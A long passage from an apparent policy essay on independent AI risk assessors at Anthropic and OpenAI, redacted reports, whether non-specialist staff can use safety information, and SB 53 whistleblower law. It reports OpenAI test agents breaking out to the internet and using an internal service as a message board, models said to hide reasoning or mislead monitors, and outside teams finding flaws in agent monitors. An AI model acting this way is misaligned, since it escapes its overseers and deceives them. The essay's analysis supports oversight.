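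Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, and that assessors it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new assessors. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it usually redacted confidential information, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an assessor from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

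More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR set out its own conditions on 14 October. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also said that assessors running their own experiments on unreleased models should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that "an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

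### Six assessors inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

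According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Anthropic is also encouraging staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer can therefore answer a METR researcher's question without first checking whether that is allowed. This goes further than anything in Anthropic's published rules on risk reports, and it takes the company little effort.

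Accounts differ on the exclusions. The Reuters story that NDTV carried describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, also from Reuters, lists customer data, privileged information and "certain model architecture details" as grounds for redaction, which would mean METR might see some of this material but not publish it. The difference matters a great deal for METR's work because, if a new design made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, an assessor who had seen it could at least warn that monitoring had become less reliable.

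Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside assessors, and only METR is in the top one. Assessors in the bottom tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier will get more information and won't need approval. Anthropic can still make redactions, but the assessors can publicly challenge them. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards.

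An assessor that hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason not to annoy the company that decides on promotions. There is a decent argument for starting with little trust, particularly on biological weapons. But Anthropic can currently block the report on the subject where the public most needs a frank outside opinion.

### OpenAI's pilot

One employee each from METR and Redwood had already spent three weeks inside OpenAI attacking the system that monitors its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, METR reported on 22 October. A METR employee had also spent three weeks doing similar work at Anthropic, with similar results. These visits are probably the best evidence of what outside experts add, because one or two people quickly found faults in systems that the companies' own specialists had built.

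On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months. OpenAI can redact evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
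| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its priorities within that run. A broader test of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks, with eight more planned for early 2027. No publishing of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by examining the inside of the model | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

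OpenAI will share things that few outsiders have seen, including model checkpoints (saved versions from different stages of training), source code and monitoring records. This is still well short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors cannot see the company's internal Slack messages, and none of the four projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's project was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

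The rules on talking to employees are the most restrictive. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, and Apollo can't publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it. For example, if an engineer mentioned that her team had skipped a test, Apollo could look for a record of the test and report that none exists, but it could not publish the claim on her word alone.

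Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026, said that in the week he left, assessors were still negotiating for small improvements in access despite Altman's promise. He has a grievance, but OpenAI's footnote suggests the gap he described was real.

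### The assessment that lost its evidence

Anthropic's earlier project with METR is the clearest test of whether published conclusions can replace raw material. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. On 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

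Anthropic showed METR a great deal of internal information. The extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The two Anthropic staff members who knew most about measuring the acceleration also met METR often. The interviews had a wide scope, agreed in advance, that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

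METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. It also replaced the detailed description of the data METR had seen with a summary. METR could respond only by disclosing its level of access, the existence of redactions, and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR conceded that readers had to trust its judgment more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the data.

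Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he thought that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would help other developers go faster, worsening the danger METR was worried about.

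This is a serious argument against publication, and it shows that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. It is a much weaker argument against showing the full report to a second assessor, or to employees who already know most of the secrets. Anthropic could, for example, show METR's full text to the employees who read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports. Outside readers would still have to take somebody's word for the findings, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's reading of evidence that its own researchers found hard to interpret.

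The terms of 15 October might have produced a different result. McCandlish said the project was separate from the new arrangement, under which Anthropic's redactions are supposed to be narrow. Redactions for customer data, legal privilege or architecture wouldn't obviously cover a chart of how fast models are improving, though they might cover an explanation of that pace if Anthropic interprets "architecture" broadly. METR's first report under those terms should make this clearer.

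### Who chooses the assessor

In *Detroit Edison*, the company offered to show its tests to a psychologist of the union's choice, whereas AI developers choose their own assessors. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't pick its examiners or send them away. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, and that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but the staffing figures support him. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so the six at Anthropic are roughly a quarter of them.

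A developer that chooses its assessors can also stop inviting them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that assessors know, explicitly or implicitly, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". The one-page White House accord that President Trump and AI executives signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding", commits the companies to independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it. An assessor that publishes something damaging has little recourse if the developer doesn't invite it again.

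METR's record suggests that this pressure softens the wording of its reports more than their conclusions. Shortly before Anthropic's planned initial public offering, when the company had a lot to lose, METR published the finding that Anthropic had understated its acceleration. The pressure probably has a larger effect on which subjects METR investigates. METR can refuse to sign off on a bad argument, but it can't investigate something the developer has put out of scope, and it may not get the next project if it insists.

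An independent body, rather than the company, could choose the assessor. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can already require an outside review, and elected employee representatives could nominate one member of each assessment team. The assessor would sign the same confidentiality agreement as METR, so the company's secrets would be no less safe.

Outside assessors bring some security risks of their own. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having METR's staff work on Anthropic's laptops removes much of this risk.

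### Who tells the assessor where to look

An assessor who starts from a company's report inherits its omissions. Even an expert reading Anthropic's February report would have had no particular reason to ask about the contractor platforms. Someone who worked on those platforms might have noticed the missing filters.

The Hugging Face inquiry had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Wijk and colleagues had to return to OpenAI in early August to find out how the company had put together the data it gave them. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Until then they had also misread "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the agents' messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was an agent's name. They caught the mistake in time, but only two weeks after the original two-day visit would have ended.

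The transcripts were also too long for the outside team to read in full, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. OpenAI's own staff would have as much to read, and Anthropic uses Claude to review its logs, so the volume of material is no reason to prefer employees as readers. But it does make a tip from someone who remembers the incident more valuable.

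The help can go the other way too, since gathering material for METR led Anthropic's staff to the fourth break-in.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on whether employees can approach assessors themselves. Suppose *k* of a developer's *N* employees know about a problem and the assessors interview *n* people chosen at random. The chance of reaching at least one who knows is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^n$$

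If 10 of 5,000 employees know about a problem and assessors interview 15 employees chosen at random, the number METR interviewed at Anthropic, the chance of reaching at least one who knows is 3%. Reaching 50% would take nearly 350 interviews. Real assessors do better because they ask for the people most likely to know, though a company that picks the interviewees could make the odds worse. If all ten may contact the assessors privately and each has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance of hearing from at least one is 65%. That chance would be lower if they all had the same manager and the same fears, since if one stayed silent, the others would be more likely to as well.

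OpenAI's pilot is weak on this point because its assessors speak to people the company has selected. The company's dismissal of three researchers over contact with an outside researcher is also unlikely to encourage volunteers. Anthropic's instruction to staff to treat METR as colleagues is much better, although it may not cover the contractors on its rating platforms. Even willing employees can only pass on what they have seen, so if a developer used outside assessors as a reason to show its staff less, fewer people would know enough to contact the assessors.

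Anthropic could measure how much employees add to outside review. METR has reviewed the August risk report's sections on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could ask employees who have the unredacted text for their objections to those sections before they read METR's reviews, then have someone outside the company compare the objections with METR's findings. If METR had already found nearly every serious error, the case for relying on assessors would be much stronger. If employees had spotted omissions that METR missed, Anthropic would know which teams those employees were on and whom METR should talk to first next time.

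## Whether people without specialist training can use safety information

That comparison would show what Anthropic's present readers add to METR's work. It would reveal little about salespeople, lawyers or contractors, because the employees who now get the full text may nearly all be engineers and researchers. The dispute over access is mostly about people outside those two groups. Showing an incident log to someone without training adds risk for no benefit if she can do nothing with it, but hiding it from her is dangerous if she would spot things that specialists miss. *Auchter* left open whether people without training can use safety information about chemicals.

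To use safety information well, a reader has to notice that something is wrong, judge how serious it is, and get somebody to act, without raising so many false alarms that people stop listening. Very little research on this comes from AI companies. The better evidence is about corporate fraud, chemical data sheets and medical records, none of which is quite like an AI risk report.

### Noticing that something is wrong

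Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. People other than the company's own management or board exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the US Securities and Exchange Commission exposed 7%.

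The economists also estimated that having inside information made a group 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. They counted auditors as insiders along with employees, so this estimate reflects access rather than training. The effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the frauds that led to the largest fines and settlements. If an employee secretly tipped off a journalist, the economists would have credited the press, so their figure for the share of frauds exposed by employees is probably too low.

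More recent figures support the same conclusion. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them and internal audits 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so an employee's tip uncovered roughly a quarter of the cases. Customers gave another 21% of the tips and suppliers 11%, although they presumably saw much less than the staff did.

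These numbers don't show that an untrained employee is better than an auditor at finding fraud. A company has far more employees than auditors, so each auditor probably finds many more frauds. Some of the employees may have been accountants, too. Fraud is also often easier to recognise than a badly designed safety test. For example, a clerk asked to backdate an invoice needs no training to know that it's wrong.

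Medical records are a closer comparison, because doctors write them in technical language and patients without medical training can read them. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed 136,815 patients for *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* and got 29,656 replies. One in five of those who had read a doctor's note reported a mistake in it, and 40% of those who reported a mistake thought it was serious. The very serious ones included wrong diagnoses, wrong medications and notes about a different patient. Patients with something to complain about may have been more likely to reply, so the true rate could be lower.

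A patient can catch such errors without knowing much medicine because she knows which drugs she takes and which knee hurts. Similarly, an engineer who runs a computing platform can notice when a risk report describes that platform incorrectly. Neither would be much help in finding a mistake in the statistics.

*Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008), a review of 24 studies, concluded that the sheets were often incomplete. Most of the studies that checked for missing chemicals found sheets that left some out, including known carcinogens. Neither a layperson nor a toxicologist could have noticed these omissions from the sheet alone.

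At the blood-testing company Theranos, junior staff found a technical danger despite heavy secrecy. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, both recent graduates, saw its machines fail quality checks. Shultz complained to the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, and contacted a state regulator. Cheung wrote to federal inspectors in 2015, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its machines. But both had studied biology, and they saw the failures because they worked with the tests, so a need-to-know rule would not have kept the information from them. The case is good evidence that a person doesn't need seniority to find a danger, but weak evidence about whether people who know no biology could do the same.

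### Judging how serious it is

Workers' understanding of chemical hazard information is mediocre. *An international assessment of the comprehensibility of material safety data sheets (MSDSs)* describes a randomised experiment in which workers took something like an open-book exam on data sheets and understood only about two-thirds of the information. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* cites a South African study in which only three of 12 warning symbols were correctly interpreted by more than half of the workers. The skull and crossbones was the most widely understood, at 81%.

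This is the strongest evidence here for a specialists-only rule, since an AI risk report is much harder to read than a warning symbol. But in the international experiment, age, education and experience made no significant difference to the scores. The 2008 review also linked poor understanding to bad presentation and complicated language, so some of the failure comes from how the sheets are written, which a company could fix without excluding any readers.

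Patients use safety information better when somebody checks their concerns. Bell, Gerard and Fossa (2016) gave patients a form for reporting problems in their doctors' notes. According to OpenNotes, the project behind the study, 96% of those who sent feedback said they understood the note, and 23% raised a possible safety concern. Clinicians confirmed 64% of these as definite or possible safety concerns, and 57% of the cases led to a change in the record or the patient's care. In a hospital survey cited in *Patient safety in primary care*, 29% of 2,582 patients reported harmful effects of their care, and physicians who reviewed the reports classed 71% of them as adverse events.

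Professionals who had some interest in finding the untrained readers wrong judged them right about two-thirds of the time. Reports from such readers are therefore worth a specialist's time, but a single one is not enough to justify shutting down a hospital ward or a training run.

Specialists can also misjudge safety information, and OpenAI's 2026 reports on the Hugging Face intrusion contain two examples. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. The break-in happened in July, and OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents also used an internal software service as a message board, so heavily that it failed. Security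 staff investigated and locked the service down, but the company still didn't grasp the scale of the activity.

Wider access might have helped OpenAI if it had reached another team that had seen agents behaving strangely, because that team might have connected the behavior to the outage. A salesperson would have had no better idea of what the outage meant. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A company with that many warning signs needs people who can see more than one of them.

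### Getting someone to act

Many people who find a problem do nothing about it. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites a survey in which 64% of the adolescents who found an error in their medical record took no action. Among parents who found an error in a child's record, 56% reported it. *Young workers’ perceptions about occupational carcinogens* reports that about 62% of the young workers surveyed felt comfortable enough to refuse unsafe work.

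Training doesn't obviously solve this. *Patient safety in primary care* also cites research in which voluntary reporting by medical staff missed 90% of harmful events, even though the staff had relevant training and a system for reporting.

Fear of punishment better explains why employees don't expose more fraud. Among the whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% alleged that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Money also mattered. Under US law, people who expose fraud against the government receive 15% to 30% of whatever it recovers, which makes a reward much more likely in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study and 14% of the others. Congress strengthened protection for whistleblowers in 2002, but the share of frauds exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%. The samples were small, and auditors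 exposed many more cases after the reforms, which would lower everyone else's share.

A low number of reports would not by itself show an AI developer that non-specialists cannot use safety information. The readers might have understood nothing, but there might also have been nothing to find, or they might have stayed silent after seeing someone punished for complaining. Comparing anonymous and named reports would help to tell these explanations apart.

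### False alarms

*Use of Physician Concerns and Patient Complaints as Quality Assurance Markers* compares specialists with non-specialists. Among 383,419 visits to an emergency department, there were 570 complaints about care, 537 from physicians and 33 from patients. Reviewers found preventable harm behind 9.1% of the patients' complaints and 2.6% of the physicians', and near misses behind 9.1% of the patients' and 12.1% of the physicians'. Neither difference was statistically significant, and 9.1% of the patients' complaints is only three. Still, the patients weren't obviously worse than the physicians at identifying real problems, and most complaints from both groups uncovered no harm or error.

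The OpenNotes pilot gives a better idea of how many reports to expect. Of every 1,000 patients who could read their notes, about 440 did, and one in 12 of those (37) sent feedback. About eight of the 37 raised a safety concern and, assuming one concern each, clinicians would have confirmed about five. At the same rates, 5,000 employees of an AI developer would produce around 27 sound reports and 15 unsound ones, which a safety team could handle. AI staff might behave quite differently from patients, particularly if a document they read described a risk of catastrophe.

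Dyck and colleagues also checked whether large rewards encouraged false accusations. A smaller share of shareholder lawsuits were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million in healthcare, where employees could earn rewards, than in other industries. This evidence is indirect because it covers weak lawsuits by shareholders rather than weak complaints by staff.

One false alarm can be very expensive, though. In 1995 Greenpeace activists occupied the Brent Spar, an oil storage buoy that Shell planned to sink in the Atlantic. Greenpeace said the buoy held about 5,500 tonnes of oil. Shell gave up its plan that June and later disposed of the buoy at much greater expense. In September, Greenpeace apologised because the activists had sampled a pipe leading to the tanks instead of the tanks themselves. An independent survey estimated that the buoy held roughly 100 tonnes.

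The campaign had begun well before Greenpeace took the samples, so the wrong number doesn't explain the whole cost. The activists also weren't employees. But specialists worry about this kind of mistake, in which people misunderstand their own measurement and make a confident technical claim based on it. Better access can prevent such mistakes, since anyone able to sample the tanks properly would have got a very different answer.

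### The warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic

Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times story, reports that executives told them the tests had to move as fast as possible to ship the models on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. OpenAI replied that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

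Events have largely confirmed the warning. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October that its new monitoring system, run on records of the incident, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is decent evidence that better monitoring would have helped, although it is easier to build a monitor that catches an incident you have already studied. Also in October, twenty House Democrats complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings.

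The story doesn't give the employees' jobs or teams. They knew enough about how OpenAI monitored its tests to criticise it, which suggests they worked close to the tests. Nothing indicates that they relied on a restricted document. The case shows that employees can notice a problem, judge it correctly and take it to the right people without changing anything. It doesn't show whether someone outside the safety and research teams would have noticed.

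The same uncertainty affects the warnings that Axios reported in November 2026. Axios cited more than two dozen sources and described staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who thought that upcoming models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, the sources said that some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us".

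Accounts of who the worried employees are differ slightly. Головне в Україні's *В OpenAI та Anthropic побоюються*, a Ukrainian summary, describes them as working directly with the most powerful models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that the concerns are not limited to researchers but doesn't give the others' roles. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions "multiple" employees who consider executives out of touch with the risks. Employees could hold that opinion whether or not they had read the test results.

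The insiders who have warned under their own names are specialists. In September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The lack of named warnings from sales or legal staff could mean that they can't judge the danger, that they never see the evidence, or that reporters prefer to quote researchers.

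### Whether AI can help non-specialists

A non-specialist at an AI developer can ask a model to explain an incident log line by line, which a mill worker with a data sheet in 1983 could not do. This should help most with jargon, which the data-sheet studies suggest is a large part of the problem. It may help less with judgment. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion knew enough to catch their AI agents' mistakes, and someone without that knowledge would catch fewer.

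Mythos 5 could criticise Anthropic's redactions because it had the company's internal records. An employee who gave the same model only the public text would have had nothing to compare the text with.

Conflicts of interest are also possible, because the most capable assistant available to the staff may be the model that the report assesses or a closely related one. If Axios' sources are right that some internal models mislead their monitors, a reader shouldn't rely on such a model to explain the evidence against it. An older model or a competitor's would be safer, but sending a confidential log to a competitor's service would disclose it to the competitor.

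### What would justify excluding people

The chemical and aptitude-test rulings suggest the conditions that a restriction should meet, but a developer also needs to know what data would show that it meets them. It should be able to establish four things about the people it leaves out:

1. They can't use the information even with help. Low scores on a document that they read alone would not be enough. The developer would have to give them time, a clear explanation and someone to ask, and then find that they still caught nothing that specialists had missed.
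2. An intermediary serves them as well. Problems that they would have caught must reach a specialist or outside assessor about as quickly, and they must be able to contact that person themselves.
3. Their access adds measurable harm. This could be a higher rate of leaks, using the kind of records discussed earlier, or false alarms that take up more time than the sound reports are worth.
4. No narrower limit would do. The developer should have tried removing particular passages, allowing reading only on a company machine, or asking for a signed agreement, or be able to explain why these would fail.

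Whether people without specialist training can use safety information depends on the document. Legal staff, for example, might add nothing to a review of biology test results but a great deal to a review of an incident involving a customer contract. Finding that they can't use the test results would not justify withholding information about the incident from them.

The severity of the possible harm can partly make up for missing data on the third point when the information is something like a working method of defeating a weapons filter, but not when it is an ordinary incident log. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published evidence on any of the four points.

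### A proposed test

The following experiment is the author's own proposal. A developer would take a superseded risk report, so that a leak would do little damage, and have an outside assessor plant ten flaws in it. Some flaws would take technical knowledge to spot, such as a claim that capabilities have levelled off, based on a test on which every recent model gets nearly full marks. Others would take knowledge of the company, such as a list of platforms with one missing. The assessor would also identify ten passages that look alarming but are correct, to measure false alarms.

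The developer would then assign 300 employees to five groups of 60, matched as closely as possible for seniority and time at the company:

| Readers | Version | Help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety staff | Full | None |
| Safety staff | Redacted | None |
| Other staff | Full | None |
| Other staff | Redacted | None |
| Other staff | Full | An AI assistant and an hour with a specialist |

Each person would have a day to list anything that seemed wrong and say how serious each problem was. The assessor would score the lists without knowing who wrote them. If scores had a standard deviation of about two flaws, a real difference of one flaw between two groups would be statistically significant nearly 80% of the time.

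The average score matters less than what each group adds, because a large group whose members each have a low chance of finding a flaw can outperform a small group with better chances, provided that they read independently. If ten safety staff each have a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw, at least one of them will find it 97% of the time. If a hundred other employees each have a 5% chance, at least one will find it 99% of the time, but if each of them also raised one false alarm, somebody would have to check a hundred false alarms. Adding more safety staff barely helps with a flaw they have almost no chance of finding, like the missing platform. The most important result would be the number of planted flaws that other staff found and no safety specialist did.

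If that number was zero even in the group with help, the developer would have good evidence for the first of the four points. If the group with help did much better than the group without, providing the help would be sensible. If readers of the redacted version found as many flaws as readers of the full one, the developer could give most staff the redacted text without losing much, which would be less restrictive than excluding them.

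The experiment would overestimate how useful readers are in practice, because people search harder when they know there is something to find. Most patients in the OpenNotes pilot never opened their notes. The developer could check this by planting one harmless error in an ordinary internal draft, as companies do with fake phishing emails, and counting how many people report it before the assessor corrects it. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them. Using mistakes that companies have actually made would reduce that problem, and Anthropic and OpenAI have now disclosed enough of them to fill a good part of the list.

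## What the law lets a whistleblower see, keep and pass on

An employee who finds a mistake in a risk report has to tell someone who can correct it, but she may fear losing her job for speaking up. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish certain people for certain reports, but they rarely entitle anyone to see confidential documents.

A developer can therefore legally limit what its employees are able to report by restricting who sees safety information. If a company shows a failed test to six people, only those six can report it at first hand. Everyone else has heard a rumour at best, and most whistleblower laws protect only reports based on a reasonable belief.

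### California's two tiers

SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects all of their employees when they make some kinds of report, but only a smaller group when they make others.

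Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which is older than SB 53 and covers every industry, protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law. SB 53 widened this protection in practice by giving AI developers new legal duties, so employees have more kinds of breach to report. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. So a salesperson with good reason to think her company's account of a model's dangers is false can tell the attorney general, and the company may not punish her for it.

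Covered employees, whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a danger when nobody has broken a law, if the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

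| | Any employee | Covered employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protected reports | Suspected breaches of law, including SB 53 | The same, plus catastrophic danger that breaks no law |
| Who may receive them | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | For danger: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
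| Trade secrets | Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against someone who breaches trade-secret confidentiality | SB 53 has no such exception |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not guaranteed | Required at large developers |

It is unclear who is covered. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* offers a broad and a narrow reading. On the broad reading, anyone who works on information security could be covered, because the whistleblower rules count theft of a model's weights that causes loss of property as a critical safety incident. On the narrow reading, a court might limit coverage to the safety team, or even to its members who handle catastrophic risks.

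The threshold for danger is high and hard to calculate. As LawAI points out, a covered employee who expected 49 deaths would not meet it, nor would one who feared hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. It also excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, however large. Many ordinary safety concerns fall far below it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI says it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Child-safety concerns alone would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so an employee who had them would need to point to a breach of law.

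Retaliation is somewhat easier to prove under SB 53 than that dispute suggests. The employee has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the action taken against her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for independent reasons. She can ask a court to block a dismissal while the case continues, and the judge must consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. The fine for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, but she can also sue for damages and recover her lawyers' fees.

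California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits SB 53 with recognising that employees need a secure channel and need to know their rights.

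An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53's ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. LawAI also notes that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to find out who made a report, and that this is easier when fewer people have access to the channel.

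Reports that employees make outside the company stay mostly out of public view. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. The attorney general's office must also keep the identity of anyone who uses its whistleblower hotline secret during its initial review.

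SB 53 encourages companies to share a little more with their staff. LawAI observes that an employee who doesn't know whether her employer has reported an incident might report it herself, so the company has a reason to tell staff when it has reported one.

### The narrowing in September 2025

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines and left the bill with the narrow definition of a covered employee, according to the San Francisco Public Press. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The same round of changes limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropped a requirement that independent audits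 begin in 2030.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people qualified, far more might use the protection in ways unfair to the companies, and he took seriously the developers' worry about their trade secrets. LawAI criticizes the limit but sees an advantage in it, because people whose job is to handle these incidents are well placed to judge them and should make better-informed reports.

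The argument about secrets is weak. Protection doesn't give anyone access to new secrets, and it covers reports to officials and managers, not to rivals or newspapers. The exemption from the public records law already addresses most of what could go wrong after a report is made. The argument about better-informed reports is more serious, but it resembles OSHA's argument for giving chemical names only to health professionals, and nobody seems to have offered evidence that other employees would send the attorney general large numbers of bad reports.

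Critics wanted the broader definition back. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, said the widest possible scope protects both insiders and the people the technology affects. Governor Gavin Newsom's expert group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of a serious danger to even one person, so a broader rule is workable. A contractor on Anthropic's rating platforms who noticed the missing biological filters would probably have had no protection under SB 53.

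SB 53 protects some reports made before harm occurs, though a San Francisco Public Press table wrongly listed it as offering no such protection. A covered employee can report a danger before it causes harm, and any employee can report a breach, such as a false statement by the company, on the day it happens.

### Whether anyone has used SB 53

There is no public count of insiders who have reported under SB 53. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on reports by covered employees. No court appears to have ruled yet on who counts as a covered employee.

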